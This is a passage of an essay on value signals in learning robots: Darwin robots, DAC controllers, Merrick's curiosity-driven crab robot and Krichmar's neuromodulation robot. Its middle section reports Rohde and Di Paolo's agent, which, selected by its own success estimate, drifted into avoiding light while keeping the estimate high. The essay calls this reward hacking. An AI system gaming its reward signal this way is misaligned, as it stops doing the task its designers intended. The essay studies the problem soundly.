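A robot can have a similar effect on its own experience without moving any objects. Verschure, Voegtlin and Douglas showed this in *Environmentally mediated synergy between perception and behaviour in mobile robots* (2003), using robots that had to find targets and avoid collisions. Built-in reflexes turned each robot away from obstacles and towards targets. A learning system then connected these reflexes to more distant cues, such as colours. Once the learning system's predictions were accurate enough, a third system switched on. It stored sequences of cues and actions that had led to a target, and repeated the actions when the cues came up again.

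The researchers ran 1,000 simulated robots that could use this memory for sequences and 1,000 that could not. They used entropy to measure how widely the robots roamed and how varied their sensor readings were. Entropy is higher when a robot visits more positions more evenly. The table gives the equivalent number of equally likely positions or readings in brackets, assuming the entropies are in bits, as is usual.

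| | Without sequence memory | With sequence memory |
|---|---|---|
| Positions visited | 15.1 (about 35,000) | 14.2 (about 19,000) |
| Sensor readings | 7.95 (about 250) | 6.80 (about 110) |

The robots with sequence memory covered roughly half as much ground as those that could not use it, and encountered fewer than half as many different sensor readings. They still roamed far more than a robot driving the shortest circuit between targets, which would have an entropy of 11.2. Because their readings varied less, their predictions improved, which made the sequence memory more likely to stay on. These robots crossed the threshold for switching it on an average of 3.86 times, compared with 6.31 times for the robots that could not use it.

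The sequence memory had no connection back to the system that learned about cues, so it could affect that learning only by changing where the robot went. Verschure and colleagues also stopped the learning about cues once a robot had stored its first successful sequence. These robots performed much worse, so the sequence memory alone could not explain the improvement. The improvement also required the robot's perception to keep adapting to the paths it was now taking.

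The same thing happened with a Khepera, a small laboratory robot, in an arena with coloured patches on the floor and lights as targets. Without sequence memory, the robot mostly followed the wall and came across the target areas by chance. With sequence memory, it used the patches to return reliably to areas where it had found light before. The simulated robots also faced long recall periods in which the targets gave no signal, much as Darwin X faced an enclosure without a platform.

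The narrowing was useful here because the robot's paths led to targets. But a robot that keeps to its established paths learns less about everywhere else. If a better target had appeared in a part of the arena the robot no longer visited, the robot would have had little chance of finding it. The researchers didn't test this, and their robots retained some variety in their movements. They write that the robot "develops a habit" of following mainly the established paths. Animal psychologists use "habit" in a stricter sense and have a test for it.

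### Habit or goal?

Writers on these robots have often used the language of desire. Fox wrote that Darwin VII "likes" some blocks and "dislikes" others, and Edelman described Darwin X as finding a "desired target". But a machine can reliably reach an outcome for different reasons. It may represent the outcome and act to bring it about. Or a situation may simply trigger the action that worked there before, without the machine representing what the action will achieve.

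The outcome devaluation test, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used on rats in the early 1980s, distinguishes goal-directed action from habit. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, away from the lever, the rat eats pellets and receives an injection that makes it feel sick, until it no longer wants them. The experimenter then returns it to the lever, with the pellet dispenser empty. If the rat presses because it expects pellets and knows what they are now worth to it, it should press much less, but if it presses from habit, it should carry on because the lever still triggers the response. Rats with moderate training pressed less, while Adams found that rats with much longer training carried on.

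The dispenser has to be empty because, if pressing the lever still produced pellets, even a rat with a habit would learn from the bad results and eventually stop. The test is meant to show whether the animal can combine two things it learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that the pellets are now bad, before it experiences the two together.

Apparently nobody gave any of the robots a devaluation test. Edelman describes none for Darwin VII or Darwin X, and Verschure and colleagues describe none for theirs. The abstracts on Friston's model, Darwin V and the dopamine robot mention second-order conditioning, extinction and missing rewards, but not devaluation.

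Two of the experiments can't distinguish a robot that wants an outcome from one acting out of habit. Removing Darwin X's platform made it unavailable but no less valuable, so the robot would have searched the same spot whether it wanted the platform or was only in the habit of going there. The reversal experiment with Darwin VII did change what the blocks were worth, but the robot learned of the change by gripping the same patterned blocks again, which would change even a pure habit.

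Someone could have tested Darwin X by placing it on the same reflective paper in a different room and making the platform detector trigger the wall signal instead of the reward signal. After enough repetitions, the robot would return to the original enclosure, with the platform removed. Judging from the published wiring, it would probably head straight for the old spot. Its choice of heading depended on connections from the hippocampus to the heading area, and training in the other room would probably have done little to change the connections for places in the original one. The design gave the robot no way to recall the platform and reassess its value before setting off.

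If this prediction is right, Darwin X had a habit in the psychologists' sense, though a flexible one. It could reach the same spot from different starting points by different routes, which a fixed sequence of movements can't do. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* (2022) goes further, presenting a robot controller made up of a network of habits to study how organised habits relate to cognitive behaviour. Behaviour that looks directed at a goal is thus weak evidence that the machine represents one.

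Reinforcement learning researchers make a related distinction between model-free and model-based agents. A model-free agent stores how well each action has worked in the past, while a model-based agent predicts what an action will lead to and evaluates the result. Only the model-based agent can change its behaviour as soon as it learns that an outcome has lost its value. Darwin X's prediction-error rule is model-free.

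We can reasonably say that Darwin X pursued a place, if "pursue" means that it reached the place from various starting points and kept searching there when the reward had gone. The evidence doesn't support the claim that it wanted the platform. Even "pursue" may be too strong for Darwin V, since its reported behaviour would be explained if a pattern simply triggered approach or retreat.

The difference matters when a designer discovers a mistake in the value signal, because correcting the signal would not immediately change the robot's habits. The robot would have to encounter the event again to learn from the corrected signal, and it might never do that if it had learned to avoid the event.

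## Where did their values generalise wrongly?

In the clearest published case of a value signal producing the wrong behaviour, a simulated agent at the University of Sussex gradually switched from seeking light to avoiding it. The Darwin robots provide much weaker evidence, because their designers mostly tested them with the same objects and surroundings as in training. In those conditions, a robot that had learned to value the wrong thing could still behave as intended.

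### Cues that always came together

In Darwin VII's enclosure, striped blocks came with a high tone and a good taste, and blocks with blobs came with a low tone and a bad taste. A robot that sorted the blocks correctly could therefore have been responding to the pattern, the tone or both. It could also have learned about only one kind of block. Untrained robots picked up both kinds, so a robot that had learned only to back away from blobs would still have picked up striped blocks and scored well.

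Edelman writes that after about ten encounters "vision alone" triggered the robot's responses. But his supplement lists a tone for every block and attributes the learning to "visual and auditory cues", so he may mean only that the robot no longer needed to taste a block first.

Suppose the experimenters had given a trained robot a striped block that played the usual high tone but tasted bad. The robot's behaviour at the first encounter would not have shown whether it valued stripes or good taste. It could not measure the block's conductivity until the block was in its gripper, so it would have approached and gripped the block whether it was attracted to the stripes, attracted to the tone, or using either cue to find something that tasted good.

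A difference in behaviour could appear only later. A robot that valued stripes for their own sake would keep approaching striped blocks however they tasted, while one that wanted good taste would soon stop if they tasted bad. Darwin VII's wiring suggests it would do something in between, gradually shifting from approach to retreat. As in the reversal experiment, this shift would not show that the robot had wanted the good taste, because a pure habit would change too.

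Separating the pattern from the tone would have been easier, because the patterns on the blocks were removable and a block played its tone only when the robot's flashlight shone on it. The table shows what three possible robots would do in four tests.

| Test | Robot that learned the patterns | Robot that learned the tones | Robot that learned only to avoid blobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes, high tone, bad taste (first encounter) | Grips | Grips | Grips |
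| Stripes, low tone | Grips | Backs away | Grips |
| Blobs, high tone | Backs away | Grips | Backs away |
| Choice of a striped or a plain block, both silent | Prefers stripes | No preference | No preference |

A robot might also need both cues to back away. Suppose the sight of blobs contributed 0.2 towards retreat and the low tone another 0.2. Together they would exceed the robot's threshold of 0.3, but if someone switched off the flashlight, only the blobs' 0.2 would remain, which is below the threshold. The robot would then pick up the block as if it had never been trained, despite a nearly perfect record in the enclosure.

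The experimenters had paired both pattern and tone with taste arbitrarily, so neither was the "right" thing to value. If blocks with stripes and a low tone tasted good, a robot that followed tones would be wrong about them, and if they tasted bad, a robot that followed patterns would be. The training favoured neither cue, so the robot's choice would have depended on its wiring and on which cue its sensors picked up more strongly.

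The laboratory had another way to investigate this, because it recorded the activity of every unit. For Darwin X, Krichmar and Edelman describe a method called backtrace, which starts from one unit at one moment and works back through all the units that led to its activity. Backtrace could have shown how much of the activity in Darwin VII's approach area came from the visual area and how much from the hearing area. But the result would have applied only to ordinary blocks, so predicting what the robot would do with stripes and a low tone would still have required a test.

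The group did break up such a pairing in a later robot, Darwin VIII, for a different reason. In *Visual binding, reentry, and neuronal synchrony in a physically situated brain-based device*, Seth, McKinstry and colleagues trained the robot to prefer one object, such as a red diamond, over others that shared visual features with it, such as a green diamond. During training, a sound that the robot innately preferred accompanied the target. Afterwards, the robot turned towards the target on sight.

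Seth and colleagues studied how a brain ties together the colour and shape of one object. When they cut some of the two-way connections between areas of their robot's simulated brain, it could no longer pick out the target. Their choice of objects also ruled out some wrong values that Darwin VII's blocks left possible. For example, a robot that had learned to value diamond shapes would have failed the test. The objects could not rule out every wrong value, because a robot could still have passed by valuing any feature that only the target had.

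### Why a mistaken aversion lasts

A mistaken aversion would be harder for Darwin VII to correct than a mistaken attraction, because aversion made the robot back away before it could taste a block. If a new kind of block had white spots but tasted good, the spots would excite the robot's blob detectors, and it would probably back away without tasting the block.

If blocks the robot had learned to avoid began to taste good, it would learn this mainly by gripping them in error. Suppose it still gripped one in ten of them, which is roughly consistent with its score of more than 90% correct. It would then need about 100 encounters to taste ten, although ten encounters with each kind of block were enough for the original training. If it gripped only one in a hundred, it would need about 1,000. With a one-in-ten error rate, it would taste ten of the blocks it had learned to approach in about 11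 encounters.

The better the robot had learned to avoid a block, the longer it would take to discover that the block had changed. The experimenters' score would not have shown this problem, because it counted tasting a blob block as an error. A robot with a perfect score would have stopped collecting the evidence it needed to correct an aversion. Edelman gives no figures from his reversal experiment, so it is unclear whether the aversion took longer to change than the attraction.

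### Errors that researchers did report

Researchers found some generalisation errors in a rival family of robot controllers called Distributed Adaptive Control, or DAC, which included Paul Verschure's robots with a memory for sequences. A DAC robot learns to connect its reflexes to more distant cues by changing each connection according to the activity at its two ends, without a value signal broadcast across its simulated brain.

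*Distributed Adaptive Control* (Verschure, 1998) reports that this learning rule tended to overgeneralise. The associations a robot learned first often dominated its later classifications. One robot, for example, came to follow walls without being programmed to, and could then extend this behaviour to free-standing obstacles and circle them. It would eventually return to where it started, rather than reaching somewhere new as it could by following a wall.

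This probably happens because a new situation that partly resembles an old one activates the old association. The robot then makes the old response, and the rule strengthens the old association again. Verschure corrected the problem by adding connections from the robot's internal states back to its sensory units. These connections predicted what the sensors should detect, and the robot learned only from the difference between the prediction and the actual reading, so features that an association already predicted no longer strengthened it.

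Stewart (2000), in *Learning in Artificial Life*, found another error when he rebuilt a DAC controller in a simulated world based on the video game Quake 2. He tested it for extinction, the process in which an animal stops responding to a cue that no longer predicts anything, and found none. A robot that avoids blobs never gets evidence against its aversion, but Stewart's controller could not lose an association even when it got such evidence. Darwin VII's learning rule had a forgetting term, so this result may not apply to it.

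These were faulty associations, and neither study shows a robot competently pursuing the wrong goal. A direct test of goal misgeneralisation would train a robot with a correct value signal while two cues coincided, then separate the cues and see which one it pursued. Edelman reports no such test on Darwin VII or Darwin X, and neither Verschure nor Stewart reports one on DAC. The Darwin machines could have misgeneralised because their cues were confounded, but there is no evidence that they did.

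### An agent that estimated its own success

The Sussex experiment is different because Rohde and Di Paolo could compare a value signal directly with the success it was supposed to represent. In *"Value Signals" and Adaptation*, they used simulated evolution to design an agent that approached a light while producing a signal that tracked how well it was doing. At this stage the signal had no effect on what the agent did.

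The agent was a disc 4 units across, with two wheels and two light sensors. Each sensor had a 180° field of view. One pointed 60° to the left of straight ahead and the other 60° to the right, so their fields overlapped in front and left a gap behind. A sensor read 1 if the light was in its field of view and 0 otherwise, so it could not measure distance. In each trial, the agent faced four to six lights in turn, each at a random angle and 40 to 120 units away.

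Evolution worked on a population of 30 simulated neural networks. The program kept the best third of each generation and produced the next generation from mutated copies. It scored each network by

F = F_D × F_E + 0.001 × F_D

F_D measured mainly how much of the distance to each light the agent closed, and F_E measured how well its estimate matched its actual progress. Multiplying the two meant that a network had to do both to score well. The small second term gave evolution something to improve at the start, when no network could estimate anything. F_E was √(A × B), where

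- A = 1 − (squared error of the estimate) / (squared error of always guessing the average)
- B = 1 − (squared error of the estimate's rate of change) / (squared error of always guessing no change)

and a negative A or B counted as 0. If an estimate had a quarter of the error of a constant guess, and its rate of change had half the error of guessing no change, F_E would be √(0.75 × 0.5), or about 0.61. A signal that never changed scored nothing.

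Rohde and Di Paolo needed many revisions to arrive at this formula. Even then, selection sometimes replaced estimators they considered good with less sophisticated ones. Their score was an imperfect proxy for what they meant by a good estimate.

They then examined one agent in detail because it was simple and used the most common strategy. It had no hidden neurons or internal loops, so it hardly relied on memory. The angles in the table follow from the positions of its sensors.

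| Position of the light | Sensors on | Movement | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 30° of straight ahead | Both | Almost straight, drifting right | About 0.5 |
| 30° to 150° to the left | Left only | Turns left | About 0.8 |
| 30° to 150° to the right | Right only | Turns sharply right | About 0 |
| Within 30° of directly behind | Neither | Slowly forward, turning slightly right | About 0 |

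Taken by themselves, the estimates make little sense. There is no obvious reason why a light on the left should mean success and a light on the right should mean failure. Yet the signal followed the agent's actual progress with what Rohde and Di Paolo call "amazing accuracy", and the explanation lies in how the agent moved:

1. When a new light appeared, the agent usually turned right until its left sensor detected the light. If the left sensor was off, the agent had therefore not yet found the light and was probably far away. The estimate was 0.
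2. It then drove towards the light in nearly straight segments, with both sensors on. Its drift to the right carried the light out of the right sensor's range, and a short left turn brought it back. The estimate was mostly 0.5, with brief rises to 0.8.
3. The straight segments became shorter as the agent got closer, so the estimate spent more of its time at 0.8. If both sensors were on for 90% of the time, the average would be 0.53, and if they were on for half the time, it would be 0.65.
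4. When it reached the light, the agent circled it anticlockwise. The light was then always on its left, and the estimate stayed at 0.8.

A signal with only three levels could represent a gradual approach, even though the sensors gave no information about distance. The left sensor indicated success only because this agent approached lights from the right and circled them anticlockwise. In a mirror-image agent that circled clockwise, the same estimator would have given its lowest reading on arrival.

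The estimate went wrong once in the trial Rohde and Di Paolo describe. A new light happened to appear on the agent's left, and the estimate stayed high although the agent had made no progress towards the light. They prefer to call this "justified optimism", because the agent was about to reach the light. That is a fair reading if the estimate is a prediction, like the value function in reinforcement learning. But a learning process that used the estimate as a reward would have rewarded the agent for a success it had not yet had.

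### From seeking light to avoiding it

In the next experiment, Rohde and Di Paolo let the estimate guide changes in the agent's behaviour. They started with the successful agent, kept its estimator fixed, and let evolution alter only the three connections from its sensors to its motors. The program now scored agents by the estimate instead of by how close they came to the light.

The agent quickly got worse at seeking light, even though the connections changed only slightly. After 50 generations it avoided the light, and its estimate no longer matched its progress.

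The estimator gave its highest output whenever only the left sensor was on. The original agent spent much of each trial in other states, because it had to find the light and drive towards it before it could circle. Any mutation that kept the light on the left for longer would raise the score. For example, a weaker left turn would delay the light's return to the right sensor's range, so the estimate would stay at 0.8 for longer before it fell to 0.5.

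An invented example shows how large the advantage could be. Suppose a light stays on for 700 time steps. The original agent searches for 100 steps with an estimate of 0, approaches for 300 steps with an average estimate of 0.55, and circles for 300 steps at 0.8, which gives an overall average of 0.58. A second agent also searches for 100 steps, but then drives in a wide loop with the light always on its left and never gets close. If its estimate is 0.8 throughout the loop, its overall average is 0.69, so selection would favour it.

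The positions of the sensors also suggest why the agent could move away from the light. The left sensor alone was on when the light was between 30° and 150° to the left. The agent gets closer to the light when the light is less than 90° from straight ahead, and further away when it is more than 90°. The agent was therefore moving away from the light in half of the range with the highest estimate, and nothing in the score distinguished that half from the other.

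Rohde and Di Paolo call this change "semantic drift". The estimator responded to the same sensor readings throughout, but those readings stopped meaning that the agent was near the light. Each small change in behaviour made the estimate a less reliable measure of success, which allowed further changes in the wrong direction.

The experiment combines a failure of generalisation with reward hacking. The estimate was accurate for the original way of moving but did not generalise to others. Selection then produced reward hacking by favouring a high estimate without the success it was supposed to measure. In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the reward is correct during training and the agent learns the wrong goal from it. Rohde and Di Paolo plot light seeking and the accuracy of the estimate over the 50 generations, but not the estimate itself, so its rise is an inference from how selection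 worked.

They also describe the decay in detail for only one agent, and a different estimator might have drifted more slowly or in another direction. But the explanation requires only that some other behaviour produce a higher estimate than seeking light does, and that small changes lead towards that behaviour.

### Better estimates when behaviour stayed fixed

Agents that evolved both to seek light and to estimate their success were worse at seeking light than agents that evolved only to seek it. Rohde and Di Paolo first suspected that an agent had to move less efficiently to judge its progress. To test this, they started with agents that were already good at finding lights and then evolved their ability to estimate success. In some runs they kept the agents' way of moving fixed, and in others they let it continue to evolve.

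On average, the agents with frozen movements did better at both tasks, although the second group had been expected to do better because it could adjust its movements to make estimation easier. The frozen agents' advantage at finding lights is not very surprising, since they started out good at it and could not get worse. Their better estimates are more informative. When movements could change, good combinations of movement and estimate appeared but were repeatedly lost, because a small change in how an agent moved could make its estimator inaccurate.

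This helps explain the decay in the previous experiment, which used the estimate to decide how the movement should change, although the estimate was reliable only for a particular way of moving. But even when the movements were held fixed, not every agent could make the estimate. One successful light seeker used a strategy that apparently provided too little sensory information for it to judge its progress.

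In a further experiment, the estimator could send signals to the rest of the network. Most often, it evolved a connection to itself that improved the estimate but not light seeking. In some agents, light seeking depended on the estimator, but only because the estimator passed on an inverted copy of the right sensor's signal, which helped the agent turn. A researcher who recorded this neuron would have found that its activity closely followed the agent's success, and might have mistaken it for a value system when its role was to help with steering.

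This is a useful warning for neuroscientists, who identify value systems in brains partly by finding cells that respond to significant events. It applies less to the Darwin robots, because their designers built the value systems and knew what those systems were connected to.

### The ghost in the machine

Rohde and Di Paolo used these results to support an older objection by the developmental psychologist Julie Rutkowska. In a 1997 paper they quote, she asked whether a value system is a "vestigial ghost in the machine". The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used "ghost in the machine" to describe the idea of a mind that sits inside the body and steers it. Edelman's group rejected robots that followed a programmer's rules, but in Rutkowska's view a built-in system for judging good and bad preserved a small part of the same idea. She thought such circuits could work in particular cases but were fragile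 and too restrictive, and that greater flexibility required a more general kind of value.

Darwin VII's value system was fragile because it depended on a sense of taste that measured how well blocks conducted electricity. If dirt on the contacts in its gripper had made every block seem to conduct badly, the robot would have learned to avoid all of them. The rest of its simulated brain could not have detected the fault, because it learned from taste and had no independent way to check it.

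Rutkowska also objected to "buck passing to evolution". Natural selection may well have supplied animals' values, as Edelman's theory holds, but this does not explain how a value system keeps its meaning as the body around it grows and learns, or how an animal comes to value something its ancestors never encountered.

Acquired value partly answers the point about novelty. The value system of Sporns's robot, Darwin V, changed as the robot learned, so it does not fit Rohde and Di Paolo's description of a value system as a separate part that does not adapt. But everything the robot learned to value was connected to taste, so it could learn new signs of good and bad while the underlying standard stayed the same.

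Rohde and Di Paolo go further than Rutkowska. They argue that a value system cannot evaluate behaviour reliably if it is "embodied", meaning part of the same loop of sensing and acting as everything else, because its meaning then changes whenever behaviour changes. If designers instead separate it from the loop and fix its meaning in advance, it can deal only with situations they anticipated. Rohde and Di Paolo accept that animals have structures like those Edelman described and that these matter for learning, but they deny that an animal's judgments can be made in such a structure alone.

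Barandiaran, another student at Sussex, tried to avoid using a separate judge. His 2004 paper, *Adaptive Behaviour, Autonomy and Value systems*, proposed a general-purpose value system based on homeostatic plasticity, in which neurons adjust their connections to keep their own activity within a stable range. He evolved simulated agents that searched for food, which could be nourishing or poisonous. In the agents he analysed, connections changed when the agent had an important encounter, and those changes determined how it behaved towards food afterwards.

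Barandiaran did not have to specify a separate value signal for his agents, but he still had to choose a score for selecting them during evolution. This moved the standard of success from the agents' brains to the evolutionary process that produced them, so Rutkowska's complaint about shifting the problem to evolution applies to his solution too.

### How far the objection applies to the Darwin robots

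The Sussex agent did not need to learn during its lifetime. It already found lights well with fixed connections, so changes guided by an imperfect signal could do little except make it worse. Rohde and Di Paolo acknowledge in a footnote that their task did not require long-term adaptation and that future experiments should use one that does. An untrained Darwin VII, by contrast, could not tell good blocks from bad ones at a distance, so it had a lot to gain from learning, and even a slightly unreliable signal might have been well worth having. This difference limits what the Sussex experiment shows about the usefulness of value signals, but it does not explain away the drift, since a robot that learned successfully could still drift afterwards.

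The program also used selection in place of learning. It compared whole agents and kept those with the highest average estimate, so it directly favoured whatever raised the estimate. Darwin VII's value signal only sped up learning, and its learning rule did not maximise that signal, so a behaviour that happened to produce a lot of value would not necessarily have become more common. This reply is weaker for Darwin III, in which a rise in value strengthened whatever movement had just caused it. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, which maximises reward by design.

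The most important difference between the signals is what they responded to. Rohde and Di Paolo's estimator used the same two light sensors that guided the agent's movements, and its output corresponded to success only when the agent moved in a particular way. Darwin VII's innate value signal came from a separate sense of taste, which measured how well a block conducted electricity. Conductivity doesn't depend on the direction from which the robot approaches, so learning a new route to the block would not have changed what the signal meant. Darwin III's reaching signal likewise depended on how close the hand was to the target, regardless of the path it had taken.

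Rohde and Di Paolo concede that rigidly designed experiments can fix the meaning of a value signal. Their example is the robot in *Multilevel analysis of classical conditioning in a behaving real world artifact* (Verschure, Wray and colleagues, 1995), which Edelman co-authored. The robot learned by conditioning, guided by a value system that its designers had specified in advance. Barandiaran quotes them as saying that the main characteristic of such a system is a "global signal that relates to the occurrence of salient events". The designers chose the events, and learning could not change that choice.

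This robot is a counterexample to any claim that a built-in value signal must drift. It does little to rebut Rutkowska, who had already allowed that such circuits could work in specific cases. A stable meaning also doesn't guarantee good learning. Verschure later wrote that "value based" rules did rather poorly compared with DAC's local learning rule on a task in which a robot sorted blocks by sight. The comparison is evidence against treating a fixed value signal as sufficient, although he gave no figures in that summary and DAC was his own method.

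Rohde and Di Paolo's claim that reliable judgment and embodiment exclude each other is therefore too strong. Darwin VII's gripper was part of its body, and the robot had to act to taste anything, but the meaning of a taste did not depend on how the robot had moved. Their experiment supports the narrower conclusion that if a signal indicates success only because of how an agent currently behaves, using the signal to change that behaviour can make it stop indicating success. A similar problem arises when people train an agent against a learned model of their preferences.

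The Darwin robots' acquired values were the most exposed to this problem. In Darwin V, the sight of a pattern triggered a value signal because the pattern had come before a taste, much as a light on the left had come to accompany success in the Sussex agent. If the robot had started acting in ways that produced the sight without the taste, such as stopping to look at a striped block, the sight could have kept triggering the value signal for a time. Sporns does not report that this happened.

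Darwin X's learning rule provided some protection because, away from the platform and walls, its signal depended on changes in expected reward. A robot that stood still near the platform would have received a signal of about zero, and one that repeatedly approached and left would have gained and lost equal amounts. But selecting the Sussex agent by the change in its estimate would not have been enough, because a distant light on its left produced the same final estimate as a light it had reached.

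A small change to the Sussex experiment would test the difference between the two kinds of signal. Rohde and Di Paolo could add a contact switch that closed only when the agent touched the light, and score the agent by how long the switch stayed closed. If the estimator's dependence on movement caused the drift, light seeking should survive 50 generations of selection under the new score, though the agent might well find a different way to reach the light.

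## How specific should an innate value signal be?

A contact switch would give the Sussex agent a signal with a fixed meaning, but the agent could use it only to learn to touch lights. Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier discussed this difficulty in their 1999 textbook *Understanding Intelligence*. As Rohde and Di Paolo paraphrase them, a very specific value system leaves little room for flexible behaviour, while a very general one does not constrain it enough.

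The trade-off arises partly because a value signal serves two purposes. Pfeifer and Gómez (2005), in *Interacting with the real world*, write that value concerns both why an agent does anything at all and whether the result of an action was good or bad. A narrow signal works well for evaluating results but gives the agent no reason to try anything else, while a broad signal can keep the agent busy for a long time without favouring anything useful.

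### Five signals for one arm

The table lists five signals, from most specific to most general, that a designer could use to help a robot arm learn to reach for objects. Darwin III used the second. The problems follow from the signals' definitions, and nobody seems to have tested all five on one robot.

| Value rises when | What the arm can learn | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| The joints follow a recorded movement | That movement | It misses as soon as the target moves |
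| The hand gets closer to the target | Any fairly direct route | It gets stuck behind a wall, because going round means first moving away |
| The hand touches an object | Reaching, poking and pushing | Resting the hand on the table counts too |
| The sensors register something new | Many kinds of exploration | Waving the hand in front of the camera may work as well as reaching |
| The battery stays charged | Anything that saves energy | Keeping still is probably best |

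More general signals also tend to guide learning less often. If one in 100 of an untrained arm's movements ends in contact with an object, a touch signal reinforces only that one. A signal based on distance to the target changes with almost every movement, so the arm can learn from nearly all of them. Designers therefore have a practical reason to choose a specific signal even when they would like the robot to learn more.

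A general signal can still work if another part of the design narrows the possibilities, as Darwin VII's reflexes did. Pfeifer and Bongard (2006) similarly argue that the designer makes explicit decisions, but the finished robot's behaviour comes from all its parts working together, so the value is in the designer's head and not the robot's. They also call it a deep and largely unresolved question why an agent should keep learning new skills when it could stop at those it has. One answer is to make learning or novelty valuable in itself.

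### Novelty, interest and competence

Merrick (2010), in *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning*, compared signals of this kind on a Lego Mindstorms robot that looked roughly like a crab. One motor drove its left legs and another its right legs, and each could run forwards, run backwards or stop. The robot could sense the position and direction of its motors and the tilt and acceleration of its body. It learned by reinforcement learning, and its only reward came from one of four value systems:

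- Novelty was high for situations the robot had never encountered, or had not encountered for a long time. It fell with repetition.
- Interest was highest for moderately novel situations. Very familiar ones produced a negative signal.
- Competence gave a reward of 1 while the robot kept returning to a situation and was still getting better at predicting its own reward there. Otherwise it usually gave −1.
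- The control signal was a random number between −1 and 1.

None of these signals refers to legs or walking. Merrick ran each five times for 4,000 steps, or about half an hour, and looked for repeated cycles of postures, measuring "stability" as the share of time the robot spent in them. Robots with any of the three motivated signals were significantly more stable than those with random rewards, but they did not differ significantly from each other, and all of them spent more than half their time outside any cycle. The signals differed more in the kind of cycle they produced.

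| Signal | Most common cycle | How the robot used its cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Three actions | Briefly, returning to some up to three times |
| Interest | Two actions | Briefly, returning to some up to three times |
| Competence | Two actions | For longer, and usually only once |
| Random | One action | Mostly by holding a posture |

No robot learned to walk. Typically, a robot stopped one motor and moved the other back and forth, which raised and lowered the legs on one side. Some cycles were up to 106 postures long but had no clear function. Merrick calls the results disappointing. They fit the general end of the trade-off well, since the signals produced organised behaviour without favouring what an observer would find useful.

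A more specific signal had worked on the "Ant", a simpler robot with one motor for all its legs. This signal, a variant of competence, rewarded learning cycles and penalised staying in the same posture, and the Ant learned a walking cycle of ten postures with it. On the crab, the same approach led to so much early exploration that behaviour was very unstable. The crab distinguished about 600 situations, compared with about 300 under the other signals. The right degree of specificity may therefore depend on the body, because a second motor multiplies the movements the robot has to choose between.

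Merrick also reports that the robot never left its starting posture when the interest signal, meant to encourage exploration, had no penalty for very familiar situations. Interest in that posture fell to a small positive number, but the robot valued every untried posture at zero and always chose the action with the highest learned value. It still scored very well on stability because it spent all its time repeating one posture, so Merrick warns against using that measure alone.

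### Why noise can trap a curious robot

A common way to reward novelty is to base the robot's reward on its prediction errors. The robot then seeks out whatever it can't yet predict. As it learns to predict a place, the reward there falls and the robot moves on. But some things stay unpredictable however long the robot observes them.

Suppose a robot's reward is proportional to its squared prediction error, and a lamp in one corner of the room flickers at random and is on for half of the robot's readings. If "on" counts as 1 and "off" as 0, the best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time. Once the robot has learned the rest of the room well enough to bring the error there down to 0.01, watching the lamp gives 25 times as much reward as watching anything else. The robot would stay in front of the lamp, where it would keep getting a high reward but have nothing left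 to learn.

Rewarding progress avoids this trap. If the signal is the fall in prediction error, the robot soon gets no reward from the lamp, because the error stays at 0.25. A hard but learnable task keeps producing reward for as long as the robot is improving. This makes the signal slightly more specific, because it excludes surprises the robot can't learn from.

Merrick expected sensor noise to cause trouble for the novelty signal, but novelty worked at least as well as interest. Merrick's explanation is that random readings did not recur consistently enough for the robot to learn an action that produced them. The lamp is different because a robot can reliably find it by driving to the corner. Merrick's robot also grouped similar readings into one situation, which hid small fluctuations, and its novelty signal measured unfamiliarity instead of prediction error. The experiment shows that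 ordinary sensor noise need not trap a robot, but it did not include a steady source of noise that the robot could seek out.

Rufino Bolado-Gomez and Kevin Gurney, whose study appears in *Value and reward based learning in neurorobots*, built a signal that fades as an outcome becomes predictable. Their virtual robot could interact with two objects, one of which caused a flash of light. When the flash followed reliably, the robot quickly began interacting with that object more often, then did so less over later sessions. They argue that this temporary increase gives an animal enough repetitions to learn what its action does before it moves on. If the flash had never become predictable, the robot might have kept returning to the object for much longer.

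### Several signals at once

A designer can combine value signals of different specificity. In a passage that Rohde and Di Paolo quote, Sporns and Edelman allowed that value systems might interact, or that there might be "hierarchies of specificity". For example, a robot could have a narrow signal for danger and a broad one for novelty. The designer would also have to decide how strongly each signal acts and how long it lasts.

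*A neurorobotic platform to test the influence of neuromodulatory signaling* (Krichmar, 2013) shows how much those decisions matter. Its small wheeled robot operated in a dark arena with a docking station in one corner and an unfamiliar object in the middle. The robot's simulated dopamine system responded to objects, which might be rewarding, and its serotonin system responded to bright light, which stood for danger. Bumps activated both systems. Serotonin inhibited dopamine, so the robot was cautious when the two conflicted.

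A third system, modelled on acetylcholine and noradrenaline, filtered out familiar events. Each time an event occurred, its connection to the filter fell to a quarter of its strength and then slowly recovered. The robot therefore came to ignore constant bumps but still reacted to rare ones. In an earlier version of the model, damage to this system left the robot reacting to every event and constantly switching behaviour.

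The robot had four pre-programmed behaviours. Krichmar classed following walls and returning to the dock as anxious, and crossing open space and approaching objects as curious. Each trial lasted four minutes, with a ten-second flash of light about halfway through. Krichmar ran five trials in each condition. The conditions differed either in how long a signal lasted or in whether the simulated frontal cortex could reduce it after the robot had responded.

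| Condition | Behaviour after the flash |
|---|---|
| Balanced signals | Stayed near the dock and walls for 50 seconds, but was curious more than half the time by 100 seconds |
| Longer-lasting serotonin | Stayed anxious for the rest of the trial |
| Very brief serotonin | Reacted to the flash, then soon explored more than the balanced robot |
| Longer-lasting dopamine | Reacted to the flash, but took more risks during and after it |
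| Very brief dopamine | Was mostly anxious |
| Frontal cortex could not calm serotonin | Stayed anxious for the rest of the trial |
| Frontal cortex could not calm dopamine | Explored more, but was still sometimes anxious |

All these robots detected the same events and classed them in the same way. In the second condition, only the rate at which serotonin returned to normal differed. The published equation implies that half of a rise in background serotonin remained after about 34 seconds in the balanced robot and about 104 seconds in the altered one. Less than two minutes of the trial remained after the flash, so the altered robot might have recovered in a longer test. Even so, a single harmless flash kept it away from the middle of the arena for the rest of the trial.

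A designer who checked only whether each signal responded to the right events would have missed this problem. The experiment provides less evidence about learning, because the robot chose among fixed behaviours and could not acquire new ones. Krichmar and Hwu later described reward versus punishment, and exploration versus withdrawal, as trade-offs that a brain has to manage.

Strong signals can also interfere with each other. *Neurorobotic Models of Neurological Disorders*, a review, describes an early robot by Prescott and colleagues that collected and consumed simulated food. The robot's behaviour could break down when several options were highly attractive at once.

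### Needs with a set point

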